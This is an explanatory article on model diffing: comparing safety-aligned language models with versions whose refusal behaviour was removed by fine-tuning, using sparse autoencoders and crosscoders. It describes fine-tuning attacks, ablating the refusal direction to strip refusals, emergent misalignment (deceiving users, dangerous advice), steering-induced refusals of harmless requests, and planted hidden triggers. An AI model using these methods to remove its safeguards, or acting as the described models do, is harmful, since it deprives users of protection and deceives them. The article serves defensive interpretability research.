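# Model diffing between safety-aligned language models and versions attacked by fine-tuning

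## The two models and the features compared between them

Model diffing compares the internal representations of two related neural networks, usually two versions of one language model, to find what differs between them. It is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon, but a short further training run can weaken or remove this behaviour. The change is usually visible in the model's answers. Researchers use model diffing to find what changed inside the network, partly to explain how the safety behaviour failed and partly to catch damage that a list of test questions would miss.

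### From the pretrained model to the attacked model

A language model starts as a pretrained model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large amount of text. It can continue almost any document, but this training doesn't make it act as an assistant. The developer then trains it on example conversations and on judgements of its answers until it follows instructions but refuses harmful ones. The result is the aligned model, where "aligned" means only that the model refuses harmful requests.

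Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model's weights (the numbers that determine its computations) by training it on a much smaller dataset, typically to adapt it to one task. Fine-tuning that weakens or removes the model's safety behaviour counts as a fine-tuning attack, whether or not anyone intended harm, and the result is an attacked model. Training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers is enough to do this, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which small amounts of benign data had the same effect.

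Many of these attacks use a cheap form of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction beside it:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank, $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ is a square matrix with 4,096 rows, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, $A$ and $B$ together hold 262,144, one sixty-fourth as many. Domingues and colleagues used rank 32. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) also used it in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, and made a model misbehave with one pass through 5,400 examples. Higher rank seems to cause more damage, at least in vision-language models, where *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that misalignment rose with every step from rank 8 to rank 256.

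Diffing is harder because the correction is small. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delta-Crosscoder* that narrow fine-tuning tends to leave small, highly localized changes in the model's representations even when behaviour changes a great deal.

### Activations, features and latents

A transformer, the network design behind current language models, keeps one running list of numbers for each token it reads. This list is the residual stream. It starts as a fixed code for the token, and every layer adds to it twice: first the output of attention, which carries information over from earlier tokens, then the output of a small feed-forward network (MLP). For the token at position $i$ and layer $l$:

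$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

An activation is the content of the residual stream at one token and one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, it has 4,096 entries. An attacked model has the same architecture as the aligned model and similar weights, so a researcher can run the same text through both and compute the activation difference, which is the attacked model's activation minus the aligned model's at the same token and layer.

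A single entry of an activation rarely means anything by itself. The working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern across all 4,096 entries, and that the concept is more strongly present the further the activation extends in that direction. Such a direction is called a feature. Models appear to represent many more features in an activation than it has entries, which is called superposition, so the directions overlap and cannot be read from individual entries.

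Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for separating them. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network, trained on a model's activations, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. In the TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an activation $x$ with $d$ entries passes through a dictionary of $n$ latents as follows:

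$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ gives every latent a score. TopK keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ then reconstructs the activation from the remaining latents, each of which contributes its own column, called its decoder vector. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset vector $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ to reduce the squared error $\mathcal{L}$ between the activation and its reconstruction.

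As a toy example, suppose activations have three entries, $K = 2$, the offset is (1, 1, 1), and the dictionary has four latents with decoder vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.6, −0.8). The encoder scores latents with these same vectors. On some token, the aligned model's activation is (5, 1.5, 3) and the attacked model's is (2, 1.9, 5).

| | Aligned model | Attacked model |
|---|---|---|
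| Activation | (5, 1.5, 3) | (2, 1.9, 5) |
| After subtracting the offset | (4, 0.5, 2) | (1, 0.9, 4) |
| Scores of latents 1 to 4 | 4, 0.5, 2, −1.3 | 1, 0.9, 4, −2.66 |
| Latents that TopK keeps | 1 (at 4) and 3 (at 2) | 1 (at 1) and 3 (at 4) |
| Reconstruction | (5, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 5) |

Latent 1 dropped from 4 to 1 and latent 3 doubled. If the texts that most strongly activate latent 1 were refusals, a researcher would have a first guess at what the attack did. But the two reconstructions differ by (−3, 0, 2), while the true activation difference is (−3, 0.4, 2). The change in the middle entry is lost because latent 2 was not kept in either model's reconstruction.

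Real dictionaries lose information in the same way. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Some latents also die during training, meaning they stop activating on any input. Up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, and 7% died in the largest autoencoder even with countermeasures. A latent is therefore an estimate of a feature, and it may be a bad one. If no latent changes between two models, that is weak evidence that nothing changed.

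### What counts as a change

Comparing the two models can show that a feature has appeared, disappeared, or changed. A changed feature may be stronger or weaker on the same prompts. Its direction may have rotated, so that the two models represent the same concept with somewhat different vectors. The contexts that trigger it may also have shifted. For example, a refusal feature may still respond to questions about explosives but no longer to questions about fraud.

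Strength is the easiest of these to measure. The usual quantity is the activation shift of latent $i$,

$$\Delta_i = Z_i^{\mathrm{attacked}} - Z_i^{\mathrm{reference}}$$

where $Z_i$ is the latent's average activation over the tokens of a fixed set of prompts. Vetter and colleagues compute it over 44 prompts that tend to draw out bad behaviour. The average hides things, of course. A latent that becomes stronger on half the prompts and weaker on the other half can have a shift of zero.

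Showing that a feature first appeared during fine-tuning is much harder. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from pretraining text and applied it to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. This method can reveal a latent that was nearly inactive before fine-tuning and active afterwards. But the autoencoder has no latent for a direction that did not exist when it was trained, so that direction would end up in the reconstruction error or spread across unrelated latents. Wang and colleagues expected this to be a minor problem because brief fine-tuning leaves most representations unchanged. They suggested that longer training might call for crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from both models at once.

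How we describe a change in a feature depends on the reference model. Suppose a refusal latent has an average activation of 0.2 in the pretrained model, 3.0 in the aligned model and 0.3 in the attacked model. The latent has collapsed relative to the aligned model but barely changed relative to the pretrained model, so it is correct to say both that the latent collapsed and that the attack undid the safety training.

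Fine-tuning on bad medical advice will raise latents for medical vocabulary, and so will fine-tuning on good medical advice. To isolate the effect of the bad advice, Vetter and colleagues fine-tune the same aligned model on benign data from the same domain and use this control model as the reference, so that the vocabulary changes cancel out. If benign fine-tuning also weakens refusal, that loss occurs in both models and cancels out too. Measuring how much safety an attack removed therefore requires comparing the attacked model with the original aligned model.

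It is also not obvious which data are benign. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports that 5.88% of coherent answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after fine-tuning on scatological ones, though neither kind of preference is malicious. Domingues and colleagues found misalignment rates near zero using controls with the same prompts as the harmful data but aligned answers. The stricter matching looks like the better practice.

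### Steering, ablation and the refusal direction

A latent that changed may have caused the new behaviour, or it may be a by-product of whatever did. Researchers separate the two by intervening on the model while it generates text. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v$$

where $v$ is, for instance, a latent's decoder vector and $\alpha$ is the strength. In the toy case, adding 3 × (1, 0, 0) to the attacked model's activation gives (5, 1.9, 5), which restores the first entry to its value in the aligned model. Directional ablation removes a direction altogether. With $\hat{r}$ a vector of length 1,

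$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\mathsf{T}}x$$

so that ablating (1, 0, 0) turns the aligned model's (5, 1.5, 3) into (0, 1.5, 3). Steering tests whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the model needs it. In a diff, the standard check is to steer the aligned model towards the latent, to see whether the bad behaviour starts, and the attacked model away from it, to see whether it stops. Success is good evidence that the direction can control the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the attack worked through that direction, since other routes to the same behaviour may exist.

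Steering strongly enough along almost any direction makes the output incoherent, and a grader may well give incoherent answers a low alignment score. Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues therefore limit the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent. Vetter and colleagues also steer 50 randomly chosen latents per model, which shows how much misbehaviour steering produces on its own.

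The best-known use of both interventions concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) recorded a chat model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the template tokens between the user's instruction and the reply. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one, which gave many candidate vectors. They tested the candidates on held-out instructions and chose the one that worked best as the refusal direction. Ablating it had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and the model otherwise had to behave much as before.

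They repeated this in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction at every layer and token sharply reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga can be dangerous. The ablation can also be made permanent by editing the weights, with little damage to general ability. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after the edit and 79.9 before. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, did drop consistently. The edit also worked better in some settings than others: on one benchmark of harmful requests, it succeeded 22.6% of the time on Llama-2 7B with that model's default system prompt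 and 79.9% without it.

The refusal direction is a known reference point for model diffing, because an attack that removes refusal should change how the model computes or uses it. Either harmful requests no longer move the activation along the direction, or they still do but the later layers no longer respond to it. If a model has stopped refusing and the diff finds nothing related to this direction, the diff is probably incomplete.

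The refusal direction is less clearly defined than the title of Arditi and colleagues' paper suggests. They acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Later work, summarized in *Minionese* (2026), found cones of directions that can each control refusal. It also separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction, so a jailbroken model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. One direction is probably enough to detect that a model has lost refusal, but it may not be enough to explain how the loss happened.

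### Emergent misalignment

Some attacked models do worse things than comply with harmful requests. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The users in the data had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The resulting model misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice, and Domingues and colleagues mention advice to users to electrocute themselves. This pattern of broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task is called emergent misalignment.

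Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusal because the model gives harmful answers even to innocent questions, not just to people who ask for harmful help. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with no refusal training became about as misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice as the ordinary version did, so eroded refusal training can hardly be the whole explanation.

Researchers usually measure misalignment by asking the model eight open-ended questions and having a second language model grade the answers. One question asks how to make a quick buck, another comes from a user who feels bored, and a third offers to grant the model a wish. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes the original procedure, in which GPT-4o scores each answer twice from 0 to 100, once for alignment and once for coherence. An answer counts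 as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is above 50. The coherence condition, like the limit on steering, prevents a broken model from being mistaken for a malicious one. The total excludes refusals, answers that are too incoherent, and answers that consist of unrelated code.

Excluding refusals and code can greatly raise the misalignment rate. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions, answers 30 with code, and gives 6 misaligned answers among the remaining 30, its misalignment rate is 20%, although only 6% of all its answers were misaligned. The rate also doesn't measure refusal, so Domingues and colleagues measure that separately. Some answers are bad in exactly the way the model was trained to be. A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice will give risky advice when asked how to make a quick buck, so *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct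 Mechanism* (2026) counts a misaligned answer only if it falls outside the domain of the fine-tuning data.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, and it showed no emergent misalignment on their questions. This suggested that the insecure code alone was not responsible and that the apparent intent behind it mattered. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data does become misaligned when the test prompts contain cues from the training prompts. They found the same with diluted data. GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25.0% of the time when a system prompt told it to write its answers as a Python string. This is a problem for diffing because an activation shift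 is an average over chosen prompts. If those prompts lack the cue, the features behind the misbehaviour may show no shift.

Researchers disagree about how robust the phenomenon is. In the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, training on insecure code produces it only in the coding variants, which is one reason to train on bad advice instead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as considerably more brittle than earlier work suggested. A few aligned examples at first seemed to fix misaligned models almost immediately, but differences in response length explained most of the apparent improvement. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 datasets and report that models with nearly the same misalignment rate can misbehave in very different ways. For example, one might deceive the user while another abuses them. If so, a feature that explains one attacked model may be of little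 use for another, even when their misalignment rates match.

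## Crosscoders and the refusal features of chat models

To recognise what an attack removed, researchers first need to know what chat training added, and the obvious way to find out is to compare a pretrained model with its chat version. Refusal accounts for a small part of the difference, because chat training also teaches a model to take turns in a conversation, follow instructions and describe itself as an assistant. The main difficulty is distinguishing latents that are specific to the chat model from those that only appear to be because of how the crosscoder works.

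Ordinary sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to model diffing. A single autoencoder trained on the pretrained model would miss any new directions that fine-tuning introduces. Training a separate autoencoder on each model gives two dictionaries whose latents are in unrelated orders, so someone then has to match them.

### One dictionary for two models

The crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning a single dictionary from both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (October 2024), an Anthropic research note that they call preliminary. They built the crosscoder mainly to follow a feature through the layers of one model, then applied it to two models by feeding it both models' activations from the same layer.

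Write $x^P$ for the pretrained model's activation on some token and $x^C$ for the chat model's activation on the same token. The encoder reads both and gives each latent one activation:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i^P \cdot x^P + e_i^C \cdot x^C + b_i\big)$$

Here $e_i^P$ and $e_i^C$ are the latent's encoder vectors, $b_i$ is an offset, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each latent then has two decoder vectors, one per model, and the crosscoder reconstructs the two activations separately:

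$$\hat{x}^P = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^P + b^P, \qquad \hat{x}^C = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^C + b^C$$

So the tokens on which a latent is active are the same for both models, but the direction it adds, and the length of that direction, can differ. Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x^P - \hat{x}^P \rVert^2 + \lVert x^C - \hat{x}^C \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \big(\lVert d_i^P \rVert + \lVert d_i^C \rVert\big)$$

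The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the L1 penalty, which keeps most latents inactive on most tokens. Each active latent adds to the penalty in proportion to its activation and to the lengths of its decoder vectors, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

Adding the two decoder lengths was a deliberate choice. The alternative is to stack the two decoder vectors into one long vector and penalise its length, $\sqrt{\lVert d_i^P \rVert^2 + \lVert d_i^C \rVert^2}$. If a latent's chat decoder has length 1, giving it a pretrained decoder of length 0.2 raises the stacked penalty from 1 to about 1.02, but raises the summed penalty from 1 to 1.2. The sum therefore pushes a decoder towards zero whenever the latent does little for that model. This suits researchers looking for model-specific latents, but it also causes much of the trouble with crosscoders.

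### Sorting latents by decoder norm

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its pretrained decoder should shrink to nothing. The relative decoder norm turns this idea into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d^C \rVert - \lVert d^P \rVert}{\max(\lVert d^C \rVert, \lVert d^P \rVert)} + 1\right)$$

This version comes from *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which calls a latent pretrained-only if the value lies between 0 and 0.1, shared if it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it lies between 0.9 and 1.

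| | Pretrained decoder norm | Chat decoder norm | Calculation | Relative norm | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.9 | 1.0 | ½ (0.1 / 1.0 + 1) | 0.55 | Shared |
| Latent B | 0.06 | 1.2 | ½ (1.14 / 1.2 + 1) | 0.975 | Chat-only |

The cut-off at 0.9 means that a chat-only latent has a pretrained decoder at most one fifth as long as its chat decoder.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the pretrained model behind it. The latents fell into three obvious clusters by relative norm. Nearly all were shared, and each model had between four and five thousand of its own. Some of the latents specific to the pretrained model concerned conversations between a human and an assistant that went against how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. However, the researchers chose their examples by hand and could not readily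 interpret most of the model-specific latents, so these latents can't simply be read as a list of what fine-tuning added and removed.

### How the L1 penalty creates false chat-only latents

If only the chat model uses a latent, the latent's pretrained decoder will be near zero. But the pretrained decoder can also be near zero when both models represent the latent's concept, and Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can cause this.

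They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept lies along the same direction in both models, with strength 1.5 in the chat model and 0.45 in the pretrained model, on tokens where the latent's activation is 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the pretrained decoder's length $y$ minimizes $(0.45 - y)^2 + y$. A full-length decoder, $y = 0.45$, has no error but a penalty of 0.45. The minimum is 0.2025, at $y = 0$. The same calculation gives the chat decoder length 1. The relative norm is therefore exactly 1, although the concept's true strengths would give 0.85, which is outside the chat-only range. The pretrained model still represents the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

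The other problem is latent decoupling, in which one shared concept splits into two latents. Suppose both models represent a concept identically, with decoder vectors of length 1, and its activation on a token is 3. A single shared latent has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A chat-only latent and a pretrained-only latent, both active at 3, have a total penalty of 3 × (0 + 1) + 3 × (1 + 0) = 6. The reconstructions are also the same, so the loss does not favor the single shared latent, which is the accurate description.

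Decoupling can even free a latent for another concept. Suppose both models represent harmfulness in the same direction, and that it is active in both on news reports about crime, only in the chat model on users' requests, and only in the pretrained model on forum threads. An accurate dictionary would need a shared latent, a chat-only latent and a pretrained-only latent. The L1 crosscoder gets the same loss from two, a chat-only latent that covers news reports and requests and a pretrained-only latent that covers news reports and forum threads. A reader would conclude that chat training had created a harmfulness feature, when in fact it had changed the contexts in which an existing one is active.

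In their own L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a pretrained-only latent had nearly identical directions (cosine similarity above 0.9). In some pairs, both latents were often strongly active on the same tokens, as decoupling predicts. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, which suggests that the two models share the direction but use it differently.

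### Latent scaling and the BatchTopK crosscoder

Latent scaling checks a suspect latent against the pretrained model directly, whatever its decoder norm. For a chat-only latent $j$, it finds the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's chat contribution that best fits some target $y$ over many tokens:

$$\min_{\beta} \sum_{x} \big\lVert \beta\, f_j(x)\, d_j^C - y(x) \big\rVert^2$$

This is a one-variable least-squares problem with an exact solution. The target used to detect shrinkage is the reconstruction error with latent $j$ left out of the sum. Solving the problem gives a $\beta$ for each model, and the error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is the pretrained model's $\beta$ divided by the chat model's. In the shrinkage example, the pretrained model's error contains 0.45 of the concept and the chat model's contains 1.5, so the error ratio is 0.3. A latent that really belonged to the chat model alone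 would have an error ratio of about 0.

The error ratio does not detect decoupling, because the pretrained-only twin already reconstructs the concept and leaves no error. To detect decoupling, the target is instead the reconstruction, and the ratio of the two values of $\beta$ is the reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$. In the split-concept example, each model's reconstruction contains the full contribution, so the reconstruction ratio is 1. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as truly chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cut-offs are judgement calls, but the one for the reconstruction ratio needs to be looser because even a chat-specific latent will pick up some contribution from overlapping latents.

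Latent scaling finds false latents after training, but changing how the crosscoder enforces sparsity prevents many of them from forming. A BatchTopK crosscoder has no L1 penalty. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it gives every latent on every token the score $f_i(\lVert d_i^P \rVert + \lVert d_i^C \rVert)$, keeps the activations with the $n \times k$ highest scores across the batch and sets the rest to zero. Some tokens can therefore have more active latents than others, with an average of $k$ per token. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.

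Without the penalty, keeping a short pretrained decoder does not add to the loss, so in the shrinkage example the decoder would stay near 0.45 and the latent would not count as chat-only. Decoupling, however, becomes a disadvantage, because a split concept takes two of the $k$ places on a token where a shared latent would take one, and the second place could go to a latent that reduces the error.

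BatchTopK has its own bias toward shared latents. A shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, ranks above a chat-only latent that lowers it by 1.0. Minder and colleagues tried a version that ranks latents separately for each model. It produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled, and the number of genuine ones did not rise. A BatchTopK crosscoder probably misses some real chat-only features, and nobody has a good count of how many.

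### How many chat-only latents hold up

Minder and colleagues compared the two designs on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. They took activations from layer 13 of 26, using 100 million tokens each of web text and chat data. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, about 100 of which were active on an average token.

| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
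| Pretrained-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |

Minder and colleagues found that most of the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder failed the latent scaling test, while most of the 134 from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. They do not give an overall failure rate. The L1 latents' reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of shared latents, and their error ratios ran up to about 0.5. The BatchTopK latents' reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents, and their error ratios were close to zero. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. In a smaller L1 crosscoder trained by other researchers on the same Gemma models, 17.7% of the 265 chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% range for shared latents.

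The BatchTopK crosscoder finds more chat-specific latents than the drop from 3,176 to 134 suggests. When Minder and colleagues took its 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms, to match the length of the other list, the BatchTopK list contained more truly chat-specific latents at every cut-off they tried. Many of these have relative norms just below the 0.9 threshold. Relative norm is therefore a reasonable way to rank a BatchTopK crosscoder's latents, though that threshold is fairly arbitrary.

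### Do the chat-only latents affect behaviour?

Passing the scaling test shows that a latent is specific to the chat model, but it may still have no effect on what the model writes. To test this, Minder and colleagues built hybrid activations. They took the pretrained model's activation $x^P$, added the chat contributions of a chosen set $S$ of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

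$$x_S = x^P + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^C$$

They then measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token predictions and those of the real chat model. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The better the latents capture what chat training changed, the closer the hybrid's KL divergence is to zero.

They ran this on 512 conversations and measured the first few tokens of each answer separately, because the pretrained and chat models differ most there. The KL divergence over those tokens was more than three times as large as over full answers. Using every latent in the crosscoder lowered the divergence by 59% over full answers and by 78% over the early tokens, and the results were almost identical for the two designs.

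The relative norm identified the influential latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms reduced the early-token divergence by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half reduced it slightly more than the top half. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead did identify the influential ones, which came close to the BatchTopK result.

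Over full answers, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct was slightly more useful than the part it did. The crosscoder therefore misses much of what makes a chat model behave like one, even if it does well on the opening of an answer. Minder and colleagues also gave the hybrid the chat model's true activation only at the template tokens between turns, and the pretrained activation everywhere else. This worked as well as, or slightly better than, using the best half of the latents. Of the chat-only latents, 40% were active mainly on template tokens.

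This fits with the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues also extracted at template tokens. An attack that changed activations at these few positions could badly damage the model's behaviour. But the 512 conversations were instructional and did not target harmful requests, so the percentages describe general chat behaviour, not refusal.

### Four refusal latents and a latent for past refusals

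Several of the 134 chat-only latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder relate to refusal, and each responds to something different. Minder and colleagues read the texts that activated a latent, guessed what it represented, and wrote short prompts to check the guess. The table gives each latent's highest activation on four of these prompts.

| Latent | Apparent trigger | How to build a bomb | Why men are so evil | Dislike of French people | Whether sex should hurt |
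|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70149 | Requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7736 | Sensitive topics in general | 64.9 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 |
| 24613 | Harmful content in the user's message | 77.2 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 20384 | Stereotypes about groups of people | 0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0 |

Each label is based on a handful of prompts and could easily be too narrow or too broad. Still, neither latent 70149 nor latent 20384 is active at all on the prompts that strongly activate the other. If this separation holds in general, an attack could weaken one kind of refusal and leave another intact. A diff that used only prompts about weapons would miss any change in latent 20384.

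Latent 38009, by contrast, becomes active after the model has refused. It reached 44.8 after a refusal to insult Swiss people and 29.1 after a refusal to answer the harmless question of where Paris is. It seems to represent that a refusal has taken place, whatever the reason, and 96.6% of its activations fall on template tokens. In an attacked model that never refuses, this latent's activation would collapse, but only as a by-product of the attack, so the collapse would not show how the attack worked.

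Minder and colleagues tested whether two of the decoder vectors cause refusals by steering the chat model with them. They asked the model how to make cheese and added one vector at a time to its activations on the user's message, scaled to the highest activation they had recorded for that latent. With latent 70149, the model declined to give instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned the need for specific knowledge and safety precautions. With latent 20384, it warned about harmful stereotypes. Both times, it still went on to talk about making cheese.

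The difference between the two excuses is good evidence that the latents carry different reasons for refusing rather than one general refusal signal. The evidence for latent 20384 is weaker, because steering with it required five times its highest recorded activation. Steering also doesn't show whether the model needs latent 70149 to refuse a question about bombs. Testing that would require ablating the latent.

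The rest of the chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues describe have little to do with safety. Some respond when a user states something false, asks about the model's own feelings, leaves out necessary information, or asks about events the model can't know of. Others track jokes, requests for a summary and the length of answer the user wants. An attack that removes refusal could leave all of these intact, and a diff between the attacked model and the pretrained model would then show a chat model with a few latents missing.

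A crosscoder also can't show whether chat training created these latents or only changed when existing directions become active, which Minder and colleagues list as an important limitation. Deciding whether refusal is a new feature or a reused one requires other tools.

### Why exclusive latents are dense, and a remedy

Anthropic's interpretability team returned to the method in 2025 because the model-specific latents remained hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a smaller Claude model with its fine-tuned version and found that latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared latents. Many of the exclusive latents responded to several unrelated things, which made them nearly useless for diffing, since a change in a latent's average activation could come from any of those things.

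They traced the problem to competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose that, on each token where it is active, a latent reduces the reconstruction error by 1.0 and adds a penalty of 0.4 for each model it serves. A shared latent then lowers the total loss by 1.2 per token, and an exclusive latent by only 0.6. When the dictionary has fewer places than the models have features, an exclusive latent has to be active on about twice as many tokens to lower the loss as much as a shared one, which it does by merging several exclusive features into one.

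Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial activations whose true features they knew. With 300 shared features, 75 exclusive features per model, and 4,096 latents, exclusive latents were no denser than shared ones. With 500 shared features, 100 exclusive features per model, and only 1,024 latents, exclusive latents were denser. Real models surely resemble the second case, since even the largest dictionaries are far from covering everything a model represents.

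The remedy is to take some of the shared material out of the competition. Before training, they set aside a group of latents $S$, the designated shared latents, and force each to have the same decoder vector $d_i$ in both models. These latents pay a reduced penalty, while the remaining latents $F$ pay the usual one:

$$\lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i \lVert d_i \rVert + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i \big(\lVert d_i^P \rVert + \lVert d_i^C \rVert\big), \qquad \frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_f} \approx 0.1 \text{ to } 0.2$$

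The designated latents can be active often, so they capture much of what the two models have in common. About 10,000 designated latents in a dictionary of roughly 250,000 were enough to reduce the density of exclusive latents to that of shared ones.

The exclusive latents also became easier to interpret. In a comparison of a pretrained model with a version trained only to be helpful, most of them concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. In a comparison of a helpful-only model with a model organism with a planted hidden trigger, about 90% related to the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. The second result is encouraging for the study of attacks, although the researchers knew what they were looking for. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether such latents reflect real differences in how the two models compute or only more superficial differences in their representations.

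Oddly, even after the fix, the two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, on similar subjects. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model may already have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and that fine-tuning ties this feature to a slightly different context. When they simulated features that are active at different times in the two models, the crosscoder represented them as matching pairs of exclusive latents. This is much the same phenomenon as the decoupled pairs in Gemma, but the symmetry was absent from Gemma's crosscoders, where the L1 version had more than twice as many chat-only as pretrained-only latents.

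In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extended the method to models with different architectures by reserving one group of latents for each model and another for what the models share. Among other features, they found one in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that controls its refusal to reproduce copyrighted text. In tests on artificial data, this design recovered more of the features truly exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it generally produced more false positives.

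### Changes within the shared latents

A list of chat-only latents leaves out shared latents that changed in strength or direction. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that a few thousand shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet had decoder vectors with very low or even negative correlation between the base and fine-tuned models. They suspected that fine-tuning had changed how the model uses these concepts, but did not investigate further.

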